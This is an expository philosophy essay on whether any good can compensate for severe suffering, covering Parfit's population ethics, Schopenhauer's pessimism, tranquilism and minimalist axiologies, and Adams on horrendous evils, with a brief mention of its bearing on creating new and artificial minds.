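# Suffering That No Good Can Compensate, and the Ethics of Creating New Minds

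## What it means for suffering to be compensated

Something good *compensates* for something bad if having both is no worse than having neither. Many moral philosophers hold that enough good, later in the same life or in other lives, would compensate for any suffering, however bad. Others hold that some suffering is too severe for any amount of good to compensate for it. The dispute belongs partly to the theory of what makes a life go well and partly to population ethics, which compares possible populations. The answer affects whether people should have children, whether anyone should build artificial minds that might suffer, and whether a future full of minds would be a good one.

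A woman of thirty has a painful operation and a miserable fortnight afterwards, and then fifty years of good health. The good comes to the same person who suffered, so "compensated" can simply mean that she got enough back, and she can judge at sixty whether the operation was worth it. An infant with an incurable disease lives for four days, in agony, and dies. If anything compensates for those four days, it has to lie outside the infant's life, perhaps in the happiness of a younger sister or in what the doctors learn. "Compensated" then means something different, because the infant is no better off for any of it.

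The operation is a slightly imperfect example because surgery usually spares the patient worse pain later, and someone who thought happiness worthless could approve of it for that reason alone. The example tests the idea of compensation only through what the fifty years contain beyond freedom from pain.

### Suffering

Brady, in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, defines suffering as an unpleasant experience together with a present desire that it stop. The physician Eric Cassell ties suffering to severe distress at events that threaten to break a person apart. Jamie Mayerfeld, a political theorist, uses the word for the state of feeling bad overall at a given moment. Jennifer Corns equates suffering with serious disruption to a person's agency, which the person need not experience. On her account, someone whose colleagues are undermining her behind her back may suffer without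 knowing it.

Brady argues against Corns that grief and remorse are plainly suffering, even though they can be part of functioning well. He objects to accounts like Mayerfeld's because nobody can find, by introspection, one feeling that all suffering shares. Infants are a harder test for Brady's own definition. Cassell's conditions for suffering require language and a sense of the future, so they imply that a newborn cannot suffer at all. Critics say Brady's definition also rules out suffering in newborns, because they cannot form desires about their own mental states. Brady replies that if an infant can want warmth, there is no obvious reason to deny that it can want unpleasantness to end. That seems right, and in any case a definition that excluded a newborn's four days of agony would be useless for the question of compensation, which is about suffering that someone feels.

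In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, Kious (2025) argues that suffering in itself does not matter very much. He imagines two men who arrive at a hospital with identical heart attacks, when only one can be treated first. One is terrified and the other, a practised meditator, is calm. Kious thinks the doctor should flip a coin, because each man's claim to treatment comes from the danger to his life, and the terror adds little or nothing to it. If that holds generally, it matters much less whether suffering can be compensated. But Kious is writing about distress over threats to things a person values, and his argument depends on the idea that such emotions mainly serve to point out other things that matter. He treats unpleasant sensation as a separate use of the word "suffering". The infant is not distressed *about* anything, so it is doubtful how far the argument applies to the cases that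 philosophers of compensation disagree about.

### Moments, episodes and whole lives

Anyone who claims that some suffering is beyond compensation has to say whether they mean a moment of pain at a certain intensity, an episode (a stretch of suffering with a beginning and an end, like the infant's four days), or a whole life. Writers choose differently, and the choice matters more than it may seem.

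In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) considers whole lives. He assumes that lives can go better or worse for the people who live them, and that all possible *lifetime welfare levels* can be ranked in a single order from worst to best. The order has a zero level, above which a life is *worth living* and below which it is not. Mogensen examines the claim that some lifetime levels are so low that no amount of well-being in other people's lives could compensate for adding even one life at that level. This claim does not apply to the woman's operation, because her lifetime level includes both the fortnight of pain and the fifty years, and is high.

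The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, asks whether anything can "morally outweigh or compensate for extreme suffering". It is asking about episodes of suffering, so the question applies even to lives that are good overall. Someone might endure a day of torture at twenty, live happily to ninety, and still have been through something that nothing made up for. Unless an author specifies otherwise, an episode is the most natural unit to assume, because it is what people picture when they think of torture or burning to death. A single moment, however intense, is too brief to settle much by itself about whether suffering can be compensated.

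Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, denies that we can work out how good a life is by adding up how well the person fares at each moment. He compares a life that climbs from a deprived childhood to a contented old age with one that slides from a blissful childhood into misery. Even if both contained the same total of momentary well-being, most people would think the rising life better. If he is right, the way the woman's fifty good years connect with what came before might make them contribute more or less to her life than their sum suggests, but it would not change how bad the fortnight was at the time.

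### A population of three

Suppose, all the same, that adding is allowed, and put some invented numbers on the two cases. The woman's neighbour makes a third.

| Person | Bad things | Good things | Lifetime welfare level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | −10 | +70 | +60 |
| Neighbour | −5 | +45 | +40 |
| Infant | −31 | +1 | −30 |
| Total | −46 | +116 | +70 |

*Total utilitarianism* is the view that people should bring about the greatest sum of welfare, with suffering counted as negative. Parfit (2016) states in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* that, on this view, a greater total sum of happiness is always better. A world with these three people (+70) is therefore better than a world with nobody in it (0), and a world with only the woman and her neighbour (+100) is better still. The infant's suffering lowers the total by 30, but the other two people's welfare outweighs that loss.

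The table also assumes that happiness can match the infant's suffering, since +30 somewhere else would exactly match the infant's −30. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness could match those four days will refuse to enter an ordinary number in that cell. They will want another kind of scale, for instance one with *lexical priority*, on which happiness affects the ranking only when outcomes are equal in the worst suffering.

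### Suffering that nothing did make up for, and suffering that nothing could

"Uncompensated" has a well-known technical use in population ethics, which comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). "Suffering is *compensated* if it comes within a life that is worth living," he writes, and uncompensated if the life is not worth living. By this definition, the woman's 10 units are compensated and the infant's 31 are not.

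Parfit drew the distinction to avoid an implication of a theory he was considering. On that theory, extra happy people stop adding value once there are enough of them, while extra suffering never stops being bad. A sufficiently vast population of people with wonderful lives, each including some intense suffering, would then be worse than ten billion people living much as people live now. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. To avoid it, he proposed that when there is more suffering only because there are more lives worth living, the extra suffering does not make the outcome worse. It is bad for the people who have it, but their own happiness outweighs it for them. Compensated suffering can still be harmful on his view. If someone near the end of a good life begins to suffer intensely, that is bad, and it would be better if it did not happen.

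He is much stricter about uncompensated suffering. He holds that more of it is always bad, that its badness has no upper limit, and that other people's happiness does nothing to reduce that badness. In the later article, he likewise says that adding lives full of suffering never becomes less bad, however many there already are.

Parfit later drops the ceiling on the value of happy lives and accepts that the good in other lives can outweigh suffering like the infant's. A future with one wretched life for every ten billion very good ones could then be good on the whole, although the wretched life would be just as bad as before. His distinction is also rather coarse, because it sorts suffering by the value of the whole life that contains it. An hour of agony in a life just above zero counts as compensated, while a mild headache in a life just below zero does not.

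Suffering is *uncompensated* if nothing made up for it, and *uncompensatable* if no amount of good could have. One way to tell which claim someone holds is to change the rest of the story. Suppose the infant had instead been cured on the fifth day and lived eighty excellent years. Someone who says those years would make up for the four days of suffering believes only that the suffering was uncompensated, because the infant died too soon to receive any later good. Someone who thinks it was uncompensatable would say that no number of excellent years could be enough.

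Few people dispute that some suffering is uncompensated. Parfit thinks it clear that some people alive now have diseases that make their lives not worth living. The dispute is over whether there is suffering that no good could have compensated. Examples of terrible lives can't establish this by themselves, because the suffering in a life may go uncompensated merely because the life was short or unlucky.

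People often confuse the view that no amount of happiness can compensate for some suffering with the weaker view that suffering counts for more than equally intense happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering borrows an example from Mayerfeld in which resources can go either to anaesthetics for surgery or to a drug that gives already happy people pleasure as intense as the pain the anaesthetics would prevent. Most people would probably choose the anaesthetics, but they might do so because they think suffering counts for ten or a thousand times as much as equally intense happiness, in which case enough happiness would still compensate for it. The Center therefore also asks whether the answer changes when the drug goes to a thousand serene monks and fewer patients need surgery. Only someone who would choose the anaesthetics whatever the numbers believes that no amount of happiness can compensate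 for the patients' suffering.

### Repaid, good on the whole, permissible

Three different questions hide behind "was it compensated?", and arguments go wrong when an answer to one stands in for an answer to another.

*Is the sufferer repaid?* The legal and political literature on compensation has the clearest account of this. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, on which a person is fully compensated for a loss if he is no worse off than he would otherwise have been. She notes that this can mean either that he is as well off by some measure, or that he is indifferent between the harm with its compensation and no harm at all. The second reading resembles Parfit's test, on which a benefit is greater than a burden if people offered both or neither would take both. He adds that the burden should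 come first, because most people care less about the further future and might otherwise accept a bad bargain just because the pain comes later. The woman can take this test, but the infant cannot. Nozick's definition also fits the infant badly, because if the parents had never conceived, the infant would have had no level of welfare to compare with. Parfit's answer is that coming into existence can be good or bad for someone even though never existing would not have been worse or better for that person.

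In one sense, suffering is compensated if the outcome is good on the whole, no matter who receives the good. Parfit describes a child on whom adults might impose some hardship, either for the child's own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to a younger brother. To a utilitarian, these are equally good reasons. Most other people see a difference, because in the second case the child bears the hardship and someone else benefits. Both sides can agree about the size of the benefit and still disagree about whether it compensates for the hardship.

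*Is it permissible to bring it about?* Bringing about a good outcome can be wrong even if the victims are fully repaid. Hayenhjelm imagines a bully who repeatedly violates someone's rights and pays in full each time. The victim may end up no worse off, but the payments look like a price for mistreating him. A surgeon who operated on the woman against her will would also wrong her, even if she came to enjoy every one of her fifty years. Many people think it wrong to torture one innocent child to bring happiness to millions, but Parfit regards a population in which one person in ten billion has a terrible disease through bad luck as quite a different case, although the proportions are similar. Mogensen notes that a ranking of populations does not by itself determine what anyone should do.

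### Why compensation might fail

People have three main reasons for doubting that happiness can make up for some suffering, and these reasons lead to different conclusions even about the woman's operation.

- **Happiness has no positive value to pay with.** If pleasure is only the absence of pain or of unsatisfied desire, then fifty happy years are fifty years of nothing wrong, and they cannot repay even a mild pain. Simmons, in *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain*, identifies this as the standard reading of an argument by the pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer, though not the one he himself prefers.
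- **The good falls at the wrong time or to the wrong being.** Happiness may be worth having and still do nothing for a pain that is already over, or for a pain that somebody else felt. On this view the woman's good years come too late, and the happiness of the infant's sister belongs to the sister.
- **The good is real but of lower rank.** Happiness may count, and may make up for ordinary pains such as the woman's, without any amount of it being enough for the worst suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, leaves room for a view of this kind: one can think more happiness good and deny that it outweighs intense suffering.

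The question of compensation becomes more pressing when the choice is whether to create someone, because a being who does not yet exist has no need that creating it would meet. The woman, by contrast, was already ill and would have been worse off without her surgeon. If the being is never created, nobody misses the happiness it would have had, but if it is created and its life goes as the infant's did, there is a victim. This difference underlies the common belief, known as the procreation asymmetry, that there is strong reason not to create miserable beings and little or no reason to create happy ones.

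## Whether happiness has any value that could compensate

In the invented table, the woman's good years and other good things came to +70. The nineteenth-century philosopher Schopenhauer would have rejected that figure, as would several present-day writers who draw on Buddhism and on the Greek philosopher Epicurus. They think that for fifty years she enjoyed only freedom from pain, hunger, worry and boredom, which is worth zero however long it lasts.

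### Schopenhauer's negativity thesis

Schopenhauer called all pleasure "negative", by which he meant that it consists in the removal or absence of something else, whereas pain exists in its own right. Simmons finds two claims in this thesis, one about what pleasure is and the other about how people experience good things. According to the first, every pleasure satisfies a desire, and to desire something is to suffer from lacking it, so the satisfaction is only deliverance from that suffering. The pleasure of drinking, for example, ends when the thirst does. The second appears in Schopenhauer's remark that "We feel pain, but not painlessness", and he thinks health, youth and freedom go unnoticed until we lose them.

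The two claims support each other. If good things are absences, we would expect people to overlook them, because nobody can directly feel an absence. And if people do overlook them, that is some evidence that they are absences, though rather weak evidence, because people also overlook things that are present. For example, they don't notice the ticking of a clock until it stops.

Fox (2022), in *Does Schopenhauer accept any positive pleasures?*, explains why Schopenhauer needs the thesis that pleasure has no positive value to hold without exception. A painless state neither harms nor benefits anyone, so adding neutral states to a life that contains one bad state can never raise it above zero. A pessimist who claimed only that life holds more pain than pleasure could be wrong about the amounts, and an optimist would point to the pleasures he had left out. The pessimist doesn't need to compare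 amounts if no pleasure is worth more than zero, but even one rare positive pleasure would make the comparison necessary again.

Bather Woods, in *The Standard Interpretation of Schopenhauer’s Compensation Argument for Pessimism*, defends a milder reading, in which pleasures can be real, felt and worth having. Someone whose bullies finally leave him alone is much better off, but the end of the bullying does not make up for it. Similarly, a thief who returns what he stole has not thereby compensated his victim. If all good things are like this, they can make life less bad without compensating for any suffering. This reading is harder to refute, because a critic cannot simply point out that people enjoy their dinner, but has to find a good that is more than the absence of something bad.

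(Simmons himself thinks Schopenhauer's case against compensation rests on time, because later pleasures do not reach back to an earlier pain. That argument would work even if happiness had plenty of positive value.)

### Tranquilism

Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) gives the idea a modern form that does not depend on Schopenhauer's account of desire. Tranquilism is a theory of how good or bad experiences are for the one who has them. According to tranquilism, a state of consciousness is bad if and only if it contains a *craving*, a consciously felt need to change something about the present experience. The stronger the craving, the worse the state. A state without craving is as good as a state can be.

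Cravings arise in two ways. A smoker imagines the rush of a cigarette and wants it, or a walker notices that her shoe pinches and wants the pinching to stop. Neither accepts the experience they are having. Gloor distinguishes cravings from preferences, which a person has even when asleep and may not know have been satisfied. A student can want a degree for years on reflection and spend most of that time not craving it.

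The theory departs furthest from ordinary opinion in how it compares very good experiences. It counts intense pleasure, deep meditative calm and absorption in work as equally good, provided that nothing in them bothers the person. Gloor asks you to imagine lying half-asleep in a warm, comfortable bed at three in the morning, and then learning that you could have the most intense pleasure of your life if you walked through the cold for a minute. Afterwards you would forget the whole thing. You might go because you have made pleasure one of your goals or because thinking about it makes you crave it, but Gloor thinks it would also be perfectly fine to stay in bed.

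Gloor's main evidence concerns motivation. Someone who craves a drink can get rid of the craving by drinking, but also by falling into a good conversation or going to sleep. The person in the conversation is not missing anything, though we would expect them to be if the craving were a response to the value of the drink. He concludes that the mere presence of a craving is bad, and that getting what one craves has no special importance.

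This shows that one can end a craving without satisfying it, but not that doing so is as good as satisfying it. Gloor considers the suggestion that happiness includes its own evaluation, a felt wish for the experience to continue, just as suffering includes a wish for it to stop. He replies that some contentment, such as the kind sleeping pills induce, seems to contain no such wish. He also concedes that people could agree with most of his psychology and still value happiness above unconsciousness. Neuroscience alone would not settle who was right.

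Even if no experience is better than complete contentment, contentment could still be worth more than zero. Epicurus said that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain has gone, and someone could agree while also believing that an hour at that limit is much better than an hour of nothing. Enough such hours might then compensate for a pain. To rule this out, Gloor has to rank unconsciousness and non-existence against contentment, which his definition of craving does not do. He adds that they too are among the best states, because a state is a problem only if someone experiences it as one. The case against compensation depends on this added claim at least as much as on the definition.

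### Minimalist axiologies

Ajantaival (2024) places tranquilism in a family of *minimalist axiologies*. An axiology is a theory of what is better or worse, and the minimalist ones have the form "the less this, the better". They contain no independent goods. Positive value is *relational*, meaning that a thing is good because it helps prevent or relieve something bad. Music, for example, is valuable if it lifts someone's gloom, and friendship is valuable if it keeps people from loneliness. The opposing assumption, which Ajantaival calls the "offsetting premise", is that enough independent good can always compensate for the bad.

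The bad thing need not be an experience. The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that frustrated preferences are bad and that creating a preference in order to satisfy it achieves nothing. Other minimalists hold that lacking things that are supposed to make a life go well, such as autonomy and knowledge, makes a life worse, and that having them in full only removes that fault.

Ajantaival argues that the offsetting premise has had remarkably little defence, and that its supporters tend to assume good and bad experiences lie on one line, like positive and negative numbers. This assumption may only reflect a habit of thinking in numbers. People may also mistake a drop in discomfort for something positively good. These suggestions describe how a false belief in positive happiness could arise, but they would be stronger if there were independent reason to think the belief false, since people would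 also be expected to call some experiences good if some experiences were good.

### How a life can still be worth living

Without the table's column of good things, the woman's life comes to −10, her neighbour's to −5 and the infant's to −31. All three are below zero, so on the usual definition none is worth living. That sounds like Schopenhauer's conclusion. Most present-day minimalists reject it by changing what "worth living" means.

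Ajantaival answers that a life can be worth living and protecting for its roles in the lives of others. The woman looks after people and spares them more trouble than she goes through herself. Her enjoyment counts too, because a rested and cheerful person copes better and helps more. On this account, even a life with much suffering can be well worth protecting, and killing someone painlessly would usually do great harm to others.

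This works less well for someone with no effect on anyone. If only experiences matter to how well a life goes, a contented castaway whom nobody remembers and nobody will find loses nothing by dying in his sleep tonight. Minimalists who count bad things other than experiences can say that his death would frustrate his preference to go on living or cut short something he was trying to do. Vinding points out in *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* that a minimalist can also treat premature death as bad in itself, and may then see greater harm in it than someone with a more optimistic theory would. Gloor likewise limits tranquilism to experiences and leaves room for people's goals to matter separately.

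All of these are reasons for a life to continue once someone is living it, but they give no reason to start a life for the sake of the one who would live it. Gloor accepts this and writes that, under tranquilism, creating new happy beings is "never intrinsically valuable".

### Pleasures with no want before them

The oldest objection comes from Plato, who agreed that many pleasures are merely relief but made exceptions for some. You can enjoy the smell of a rose without having longed for one. Simmons gives more examples of pleasures that seem to relieve nothing: a sleeper wakes peacefully to beautiful music, a child at a fair watches in awe as the vendor spins cotton candy, and someone tries a food he had no wish to eat and likes it.

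On Fox's reconstruction, Schopenhauer replies that pain requires both an unsatisfied will and awareness that it is unsatisfied, so you can relieve pain either by satisfying the will or by distracting the person from it. The rose satisfies no desire, but it briefly distracts a person from everything else they want. This describes many pleasures well, especially on a bad day. It does not fit the sleeper, who was unaware of any dissatisfaction and so had no pain for the music to relieve. A defender could say that the music keeps out the morning's worries. But then the pleasure prevents a pain that never occurred, and it is unclear why it should feel like anything.

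Bather Woods drops the requirement of a prior want. On his account, we feel pleasure when we recognise, if only dimly, that we are free of some pain we could be having. His model is the onlooker in the Roman poet Lucretius who watches a ship in a storm from the safety of the shore. Savouring a meal would then mean keeping one's former hunger in mind. He also argues that pleasures need attention in a way that pains do not, as we would expect if pleasures were absences of pain. But he admits in a note that a child who stays excited without effort in the days before Christmas is a difficult case. Such cases are a bigger problem for the theory than he admits, because a baby who laughs when a hidden face reappears is surely not comparing its situation with a worse one.

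Knutsson (2022) answers the objection differently. To refute the claim that no experience feels better than an undisturbed one, a critic must start from an undisturbed state. In one standard example, a person who is "hydrated, full and warm" gets a chocolate. Knutsson points out that this person may still be bored, lonely, tired or faintly regretful, and he lists more than a hundred disturbances that must be absent for an experience to be undisturbed. If the chocolate relieves any of them, the example doesn't refute the claim.

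That is a fair complaint about casual examples, and Knutsson claims only that undisturbedness might be the upper limit of how good an experience can feel. But as the list grows, fewer people have ever been in the state it describes, and it becomes harder to check what a chocolate would add. Someone could also infer a hidden disturbance from every improvement, but then no experience could count against the claim. Knutsson says that he cannot find anything positive in his own experience when he looks for it, though many other people say they can find it in theirs.

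Gloor has a simpler reply. He can accept that the music is more pleasant than silence and that nobody was craving it, but deny that it makes the sleeper better off. He argues the same way about pizza and potatoes. Pizza may give more pleasure, but a person absorbed in eating potatoes finds nothing wrong with the meal, so calling it second-rate means judging it from outside that person's experience. He suggests that even the joy of holding one's newborn child gets much of its importance from what the child means to the parent's life, and that this joy would lose much of its appeal if it were based on fake memories.

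So examples of unexpected delight count heavily against Schopenhauer's description of pleasure but hardly affect tranquilism, which is a claim about value. They do show that tranquilism has a consequence that is hard to accept. Gloor must say that the child at the fair would have been just as well off, as far as the experience goes, in a dreamless sleep. A sleeping child would have no complaint, but that is a low standard for being as well off as possible, and most people who remember such an afternoon will think the child gained something from it. The theory is consistent and may be right, but the argument for it depends on accepting that standard.

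### A stubbed toe and a day of torture

If any of these views is right, no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme suffering, or even for a stubbed toe. A minimalist will still put far more effort into preventing torture, because it hurts much more. A minimalist can also say that a small pain is worth having when it prevents a larger one. Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, argues that this is different from compensation, because the small pain remains a bad thing that nothing has cancelled.

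On the threshold view, happiness can compensate for a stubbed toe but not for torture. Someone who holds this view therefore cannot argue that happiness has no value, because worthless happiness could not compensate even for the stubbed toe. Vinding accordingly separates views that give the worst suffering absolute priority from Epicurean and Buddhist views. He also distinguishes both groups from the position of the philosopher Clark Wolf, who holds that happiness has positive value but does not cancel suffering.

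People can hold both ideas. Ajantaival denies that anything has positive value independently of the bad things it prevents or relieves, and also gives priority to preventing *unbearable* suffering. This priority ranks unbearable suffering above other bad things. It isn't needed to rank such suffering above happiness, because happiness has no independent value on this view.

The difference also affects how much the usual examples prove. Ajantaival objects that, on the offsetting premise, a life with any amount of unbearable agony and enough pleasure would be better than one that was never troubled. Many people will find that hard to accept. But far fewer will prefer the untroubled life if the alternative is a few stubbed toes and fifty years of music and good company. If happiness were worth nothing, the second trade should seem as bad as the first. The contrast suggests that the example persuades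 mainly because of the agony, which fits the threshold view better than the views Ajantaival uses the example to support. But the contrast does not explain why happiness that can compensate for a stubbed toe could never, in any quantity, compensate for torture.

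## Whether later goods in a life can make up for earlier suffering

Even if the woman's fifty healthy years are worth something in themselves, they came after the fortnight of pain. Schopenhauer thought they could not make up for the pain for that reason, which applies to a toothache as much as to torture. The American philosopher and Episcopal priest Marilyn McCord Adams was concerned with far fewer cases. She thought that some evils threaten to ruin a person's whole life, and that merely adding other goods alongside them is not enough.

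### Schopenhauer's argument from time

In the second volume of *The World as Will and Representation* (1844), Schopenhauer writes that it is pointless to ask whether the world holds more good than evil, because the mere existence of evil settles the matter. The joy of thousands would not take away one person's death agony, and his own present well-being does not undo what he suffered before. Simmons reconstructs the argument about individual lives like this:

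1. A life worth living contains no uncompensated evils.
2. Every life contains some uncompensated evils.
3. So no life is worth living.

The first premise has some appeal. If nothing made up for the bad things in a life, it would be hard to say why living it was better than never existing. The second premise needs support, and on Simmons's reading the support comes from three claims about time:

4. In every life, bad things happen at moments when nothing good is there to compensate for them.
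5. Only goods in the sufferer's own life can compensate, whether they come at the same moment or at another.
6. Goods at one moment of a life cannot compensate for evils at a different moment of it.

If all three claims are true, nothing makes up for the bad moments in anyone's life, because compensation cannot come from the moment itself, the rest of the life or anybody else.

Schopenhauer argues that future pleasures cannot abolish a present pain because they "fill their time" just as the pain fills its own. Simmons points out that this argument does not appeal to Schopenhauer's view that pleasure is only relief. Schopenhauer went further in the margin of a notebook, where he wrote that when a pleasure and a pain come at different times, it makes no difference whether they occur in one consciousness or in two.

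If one person in a large, happy population is miserable, making everyone else still happier does not make her misery easier to bear. Simmons asks us to think about the moments of a single life in the same way, so that improving all the others does nothing for a wretched one. Many philosophers believe that one person's happiness cannot compensate for another's suffering. On Simmons's reading, Schopenhauer thinks that one experience cannot compensate for another, and that other people's happiness fails to compensate only because the sufferer does not feel it. While the woman lies in hospital, she feels neither her surgeon's good mood nor next summer's swimming. Wilhelm Windelband, a later German philosopher who agreed with Schopenhauer about this, endorsed the saying that today's glass of beer does not compensate for a thirst ten years ago.

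Simmons calls the underlying assumption an experiential requirement, meaning that a good can compensate for a bad experience only if the person experiences the two together. The requirement also covers goods that are not experiences, such as health or freedom. These may be good for someone who never notices them, but they compensate her only once she takes some comfort in them, and then the comfort provides most of the compensation. Simmons imagines a cult whose members torture their children because they believe that kindly aliens will then take the children to paradise. The parents may love their children deeply, and it is good to be loved, but being loved does nothing by itself to compensate the children.

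The conclusion is a little less bleak than it sounds. Schopenhauer's argument leaves a person's contented years with all their value and denies only that they make up for her pain. It therefore doesn't make seventy contented years worthless because of a single episode of pain, as Christopher Janaway complained. Nor does it give anyone a reason to die. Even if nothing can make up for what a person has already suffered, and her life was therefore not worth starting, it may still be well worth continuing.

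### Future selves, root canals and infancy

Thomas Nagel suggested that experience itself has positive value, apart from anything pleasant or unpleasant in it, so life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good ones. If he is right, every conscious moment contains something good, so every evil is accompanied by some good. Schopenhauer rejects the idea that mere existence is valuable, because if it were, it would satisfy us and nobody would ever be bored. Simmons thinks that goes too far, but he keeps a weaker version, that it is not a mistake to be indifferent between never existing and a stretch of experience with nothing good or bad in it.

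Later in *Schopenhauer's Pessimism*, Simmons considers whether bored people fail to notice the value of existing because their attention is elsewhere. He replies on Schopenhauer's behalf that this gets boredom backwards, since distraction cures it. That is true of someone bored in a waiting room, but some people meditate for hours with little to attend to except being conscious, and they report something closer to contentment than to emptiness.

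It is also unclear how much good Nagel would need to find. In his final statement of the argument, Simmons requires only that the goods in a life *partially* compensate for its evils. Even slight value in being awake might then refute Schopenhauer, and that value would have been present throughout the infant's four days of agony. If so little good can settle whether any life is worth living, the argument does not account for how bad suffering is.

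A more common objection is that people accept hardship for the sake of someone they care about. Parents give up sleep, take second jobs and sometimes die for their children, and it seems wrong to say that the children's good does nothing to make up for what the parents go through. Most people also care about their future selves. The woman agreed to her operation at thirty for the sake of the person she would be at forty. If a child's good can compensate a parent who cares about the child, the woman's good at forty should be able to compensate her thirty-year-old self.

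Simmons says Schopenhauer could concede all this and rest his argument on infancy instead. A teething baby has no concern for the adult she will become and has not accepted the pain for that adult's sake. Any consolation the adult later feels does not reach the baby. Simmons adds that a parent's decision to allow a painful treatment for the child's later benefit does not help, because the intention is the parent's and the child has still not agreed to anything. On this view, even if doctors had cured the infant on the fifth day, eighty excellent years would not have compensated for the first four days. They would not have compensated for an afternoon of teething either. Since practically everyone has had such an afternoon, the view implies that no life is worth living.

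(Christopher Belshaw argues for a similar conclusion on the ground that an adult is not the same person as the infant she grew from. Simmons's version doesn't need that claim.)

If a later good compensates for suffering only when the person suffered in order to get it, then adults are often in the baby's position. Two people might each spend a month in pain with a broken leg and then have forty happy years. The first agreed to let a surgeon break the leg to straighten it, and the second fell down the stairs. On this view, the later goods would compensate only the first person, though the month and the forty years were the same for both. Consent matters a great deal to whether the surgeon acted rightly, but it is much less obvious that it determines whether the patient's later life made up for the pain.

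The historian of philosophy Frederick Beiser complains more bluntly that Schopenhauer was extraordinarily sensitive to pain. Most people will put up with a root canal for the pleasure of eating with their own teeth. Simmons replies that Schopenhauer can agree this choice is sensible and need only deny that the later pleasure *compensates* for the pain. Schopenhauer could add that looking forward to dinner partly compensates the patient while she is in the chair. But if the choice is sensible because of the pleasure, and not only because it spares her a worse toothache, then the pleasure does compensate for the pain in the ordinary sense that having both is no worse than having neither.

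Someone could also accept that one moment cannot compensate for another and still hold that a life *as a whole* can. The goodness of a whole life might belong to a person at every moment, in which case it is there even while she is teething, or at no particular moment, in which case compensation does not need to happen at a time. Either way, the argument fails. Schopenhauer's answer, as Simmons reconstructs it, is that no feature of a whole life could compensate for suffering. A perfect good could not, because he thinks there is none. A surplus of good over bad would not be enough, because the order of events matters too, as in Velleman's example of the life that rises from misery to contentment. And the right order would have to include long periods of happiness, which Schopenhauer thinks nobody can have.

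This last answer gives up the main advantage of the argument from time, which was supposed to work however much happiness a life contains. If a reader thinks the woman really did have fifty good years, the argument gives them no reason to think that a life of the right shape is impossible.

### Undoing a pain and making up for it

It is true that "my present well-being does not undo my earlier suffering", but it does not follow that the well-being fails to compensate for the suffering. People ask for compensation exactly when something cannot be undone. If a neighbour could unbreak your window, he would not need to pay for it. Schopenhauer's wording blurs the difference between undoing and compensating. Bather Woods notes that the German verb *tilgen*, which Schopenhauer uses for what good can never do to evil, means both to erase and to repay, and that the surrounding pages are full of references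 to debts and balance sheets. Repaying a loan cancels the debt without changing the fact that the borrower took it on.

Some older commentators, including Johannes Volkelt and Georg Simmel, took Schopenhauer to mean that evils should not exist at all, so only removing them would be good enough. Simmons rejects this reading, partly because it would make the timing of a pleasure irrelevant. A pleasure felt during a pain cannot remove that pain from history, and neither can one felt ten years later. He is right to look for a better argument, but the one he gives depends entirely on the experiential requirement.

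Bather Woods doubts the requirement, partly because many people will not find it plausible. It is also unclear why experiences at different times cannot be related, since the woman at sixty can remember her fortnight in hospital while she enjoys her garden. Simmons would reply that the memory is a present experience, and that the past pain itself still cannot be related to her enjoyment. The requirement also fits badly with Schopenhauer's claim that any evil at all settles the matter, because it implies, as Simmons admits, that pleasures do compensate for pains if they come at the same moment. This conflict would be easier to resolve if pain always crowded out pleasure, as a pinching shoe can make someone forget that everything else is going well, but Schopenhauer also says that every enjoyment comes mixed with something disagreeable. Simmons prefers to say that Schopenhauer exaggerated.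 Bather Woods suggests that the references to time may mean very little, since repayment always comes after the loss.

It is also hard to see what feeling the good and the bad together would achieve. When the dental patient thinks about her dinner, the thought might make the drilling easier to bear, but then there is less suffering to compensate for. Or it might leave the pain just as bad and add a separate pleasure, which does no more for the pain than the dinner itself will do an hour later.

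Much of the argument's force comes from using "compensate" in two ways. In the ordinary sense, a life worth living must contain enough good to make up for the bad in it, which is close to a definition. It is much less obvious that every bad moment in such a life must have some comfort in it at the time, yet only this stricter kind of compensation is clearly missing when a baby teethes. Simmons closes with three claims that cannot all be true, given what infancy is like: that a life is worth living only if its goods partially compensate for its evils, that goods compensate only for evils they are related to in experience, and that some lives are worth living. He hopes the argument is unsound and sees roughly this way out, allowing that one might drop the first claim and say that the goods in a life can be worth the evils without compensating for them. He thinks that result would be surprising,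 though it is less so once the two senses of "compensate" are kept apart.

Schopenhauer's thought is still partly right. The cured infant's eighty years would not have made the four days hurt any less, and a theory that treats past agony as milder because things turned out well is wrong. But someone can accept that and still think the whole life was good for the person who lived it.

### Horrendous evils

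The argument from time applies to teething as much as to torture. Adams starts by distinguishing such cases in *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*. She calls an evil *horrendous* if taking part in it gives everyone some reason to doubt whether the participant's life could be a great good to him or her on the whole. Her examples include slow starvation, the Nazi death camps, torture meant to break up someone's personality, and having to choose which of one's children terrorists will kill.

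"Taking part" covers doing as well as suffering. One of her cases is a lorry driver who accidentally runs over his own beloved child. He may be physically unhurt, but it is easy to see why he might wish he had never been born. The definition also leaves room for recovery. It requires only a reason for doubt, which something else might answer, so a life that includes a horrendous evil is not necessarily a bad one.

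Adams thinks that people differ in what would crush them, and that how a life has seemed to the person living it is always important evidence about whether it was good. This evidence isn't conclusive, since habitual complainers can make the worst of a good situation. She mentions the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who astonished his friend Norman Malcolm by declaring on his deathbed that he had had a wonderful life.

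These evils differ from others less in the amount of pain they cause than in the damage they do to a person's ability to make sense of living. In *Neglected Values, Shrunken Agents, Happy Endings*, Adams (2002) says that the inmates and the guards of a camp like Auschwitz were left with the same general problem, a loss of meaning that no human being could repair. She does not think they were equally guilty, or that repair would look the same for both. But she finds the language of right and wrong inadequate for the worst cases. When a man rapes a woman and cuts off her arms, he has wronged her, but Adams thinks words like "degradation" and "violation" come closer to what is so terrible about it.

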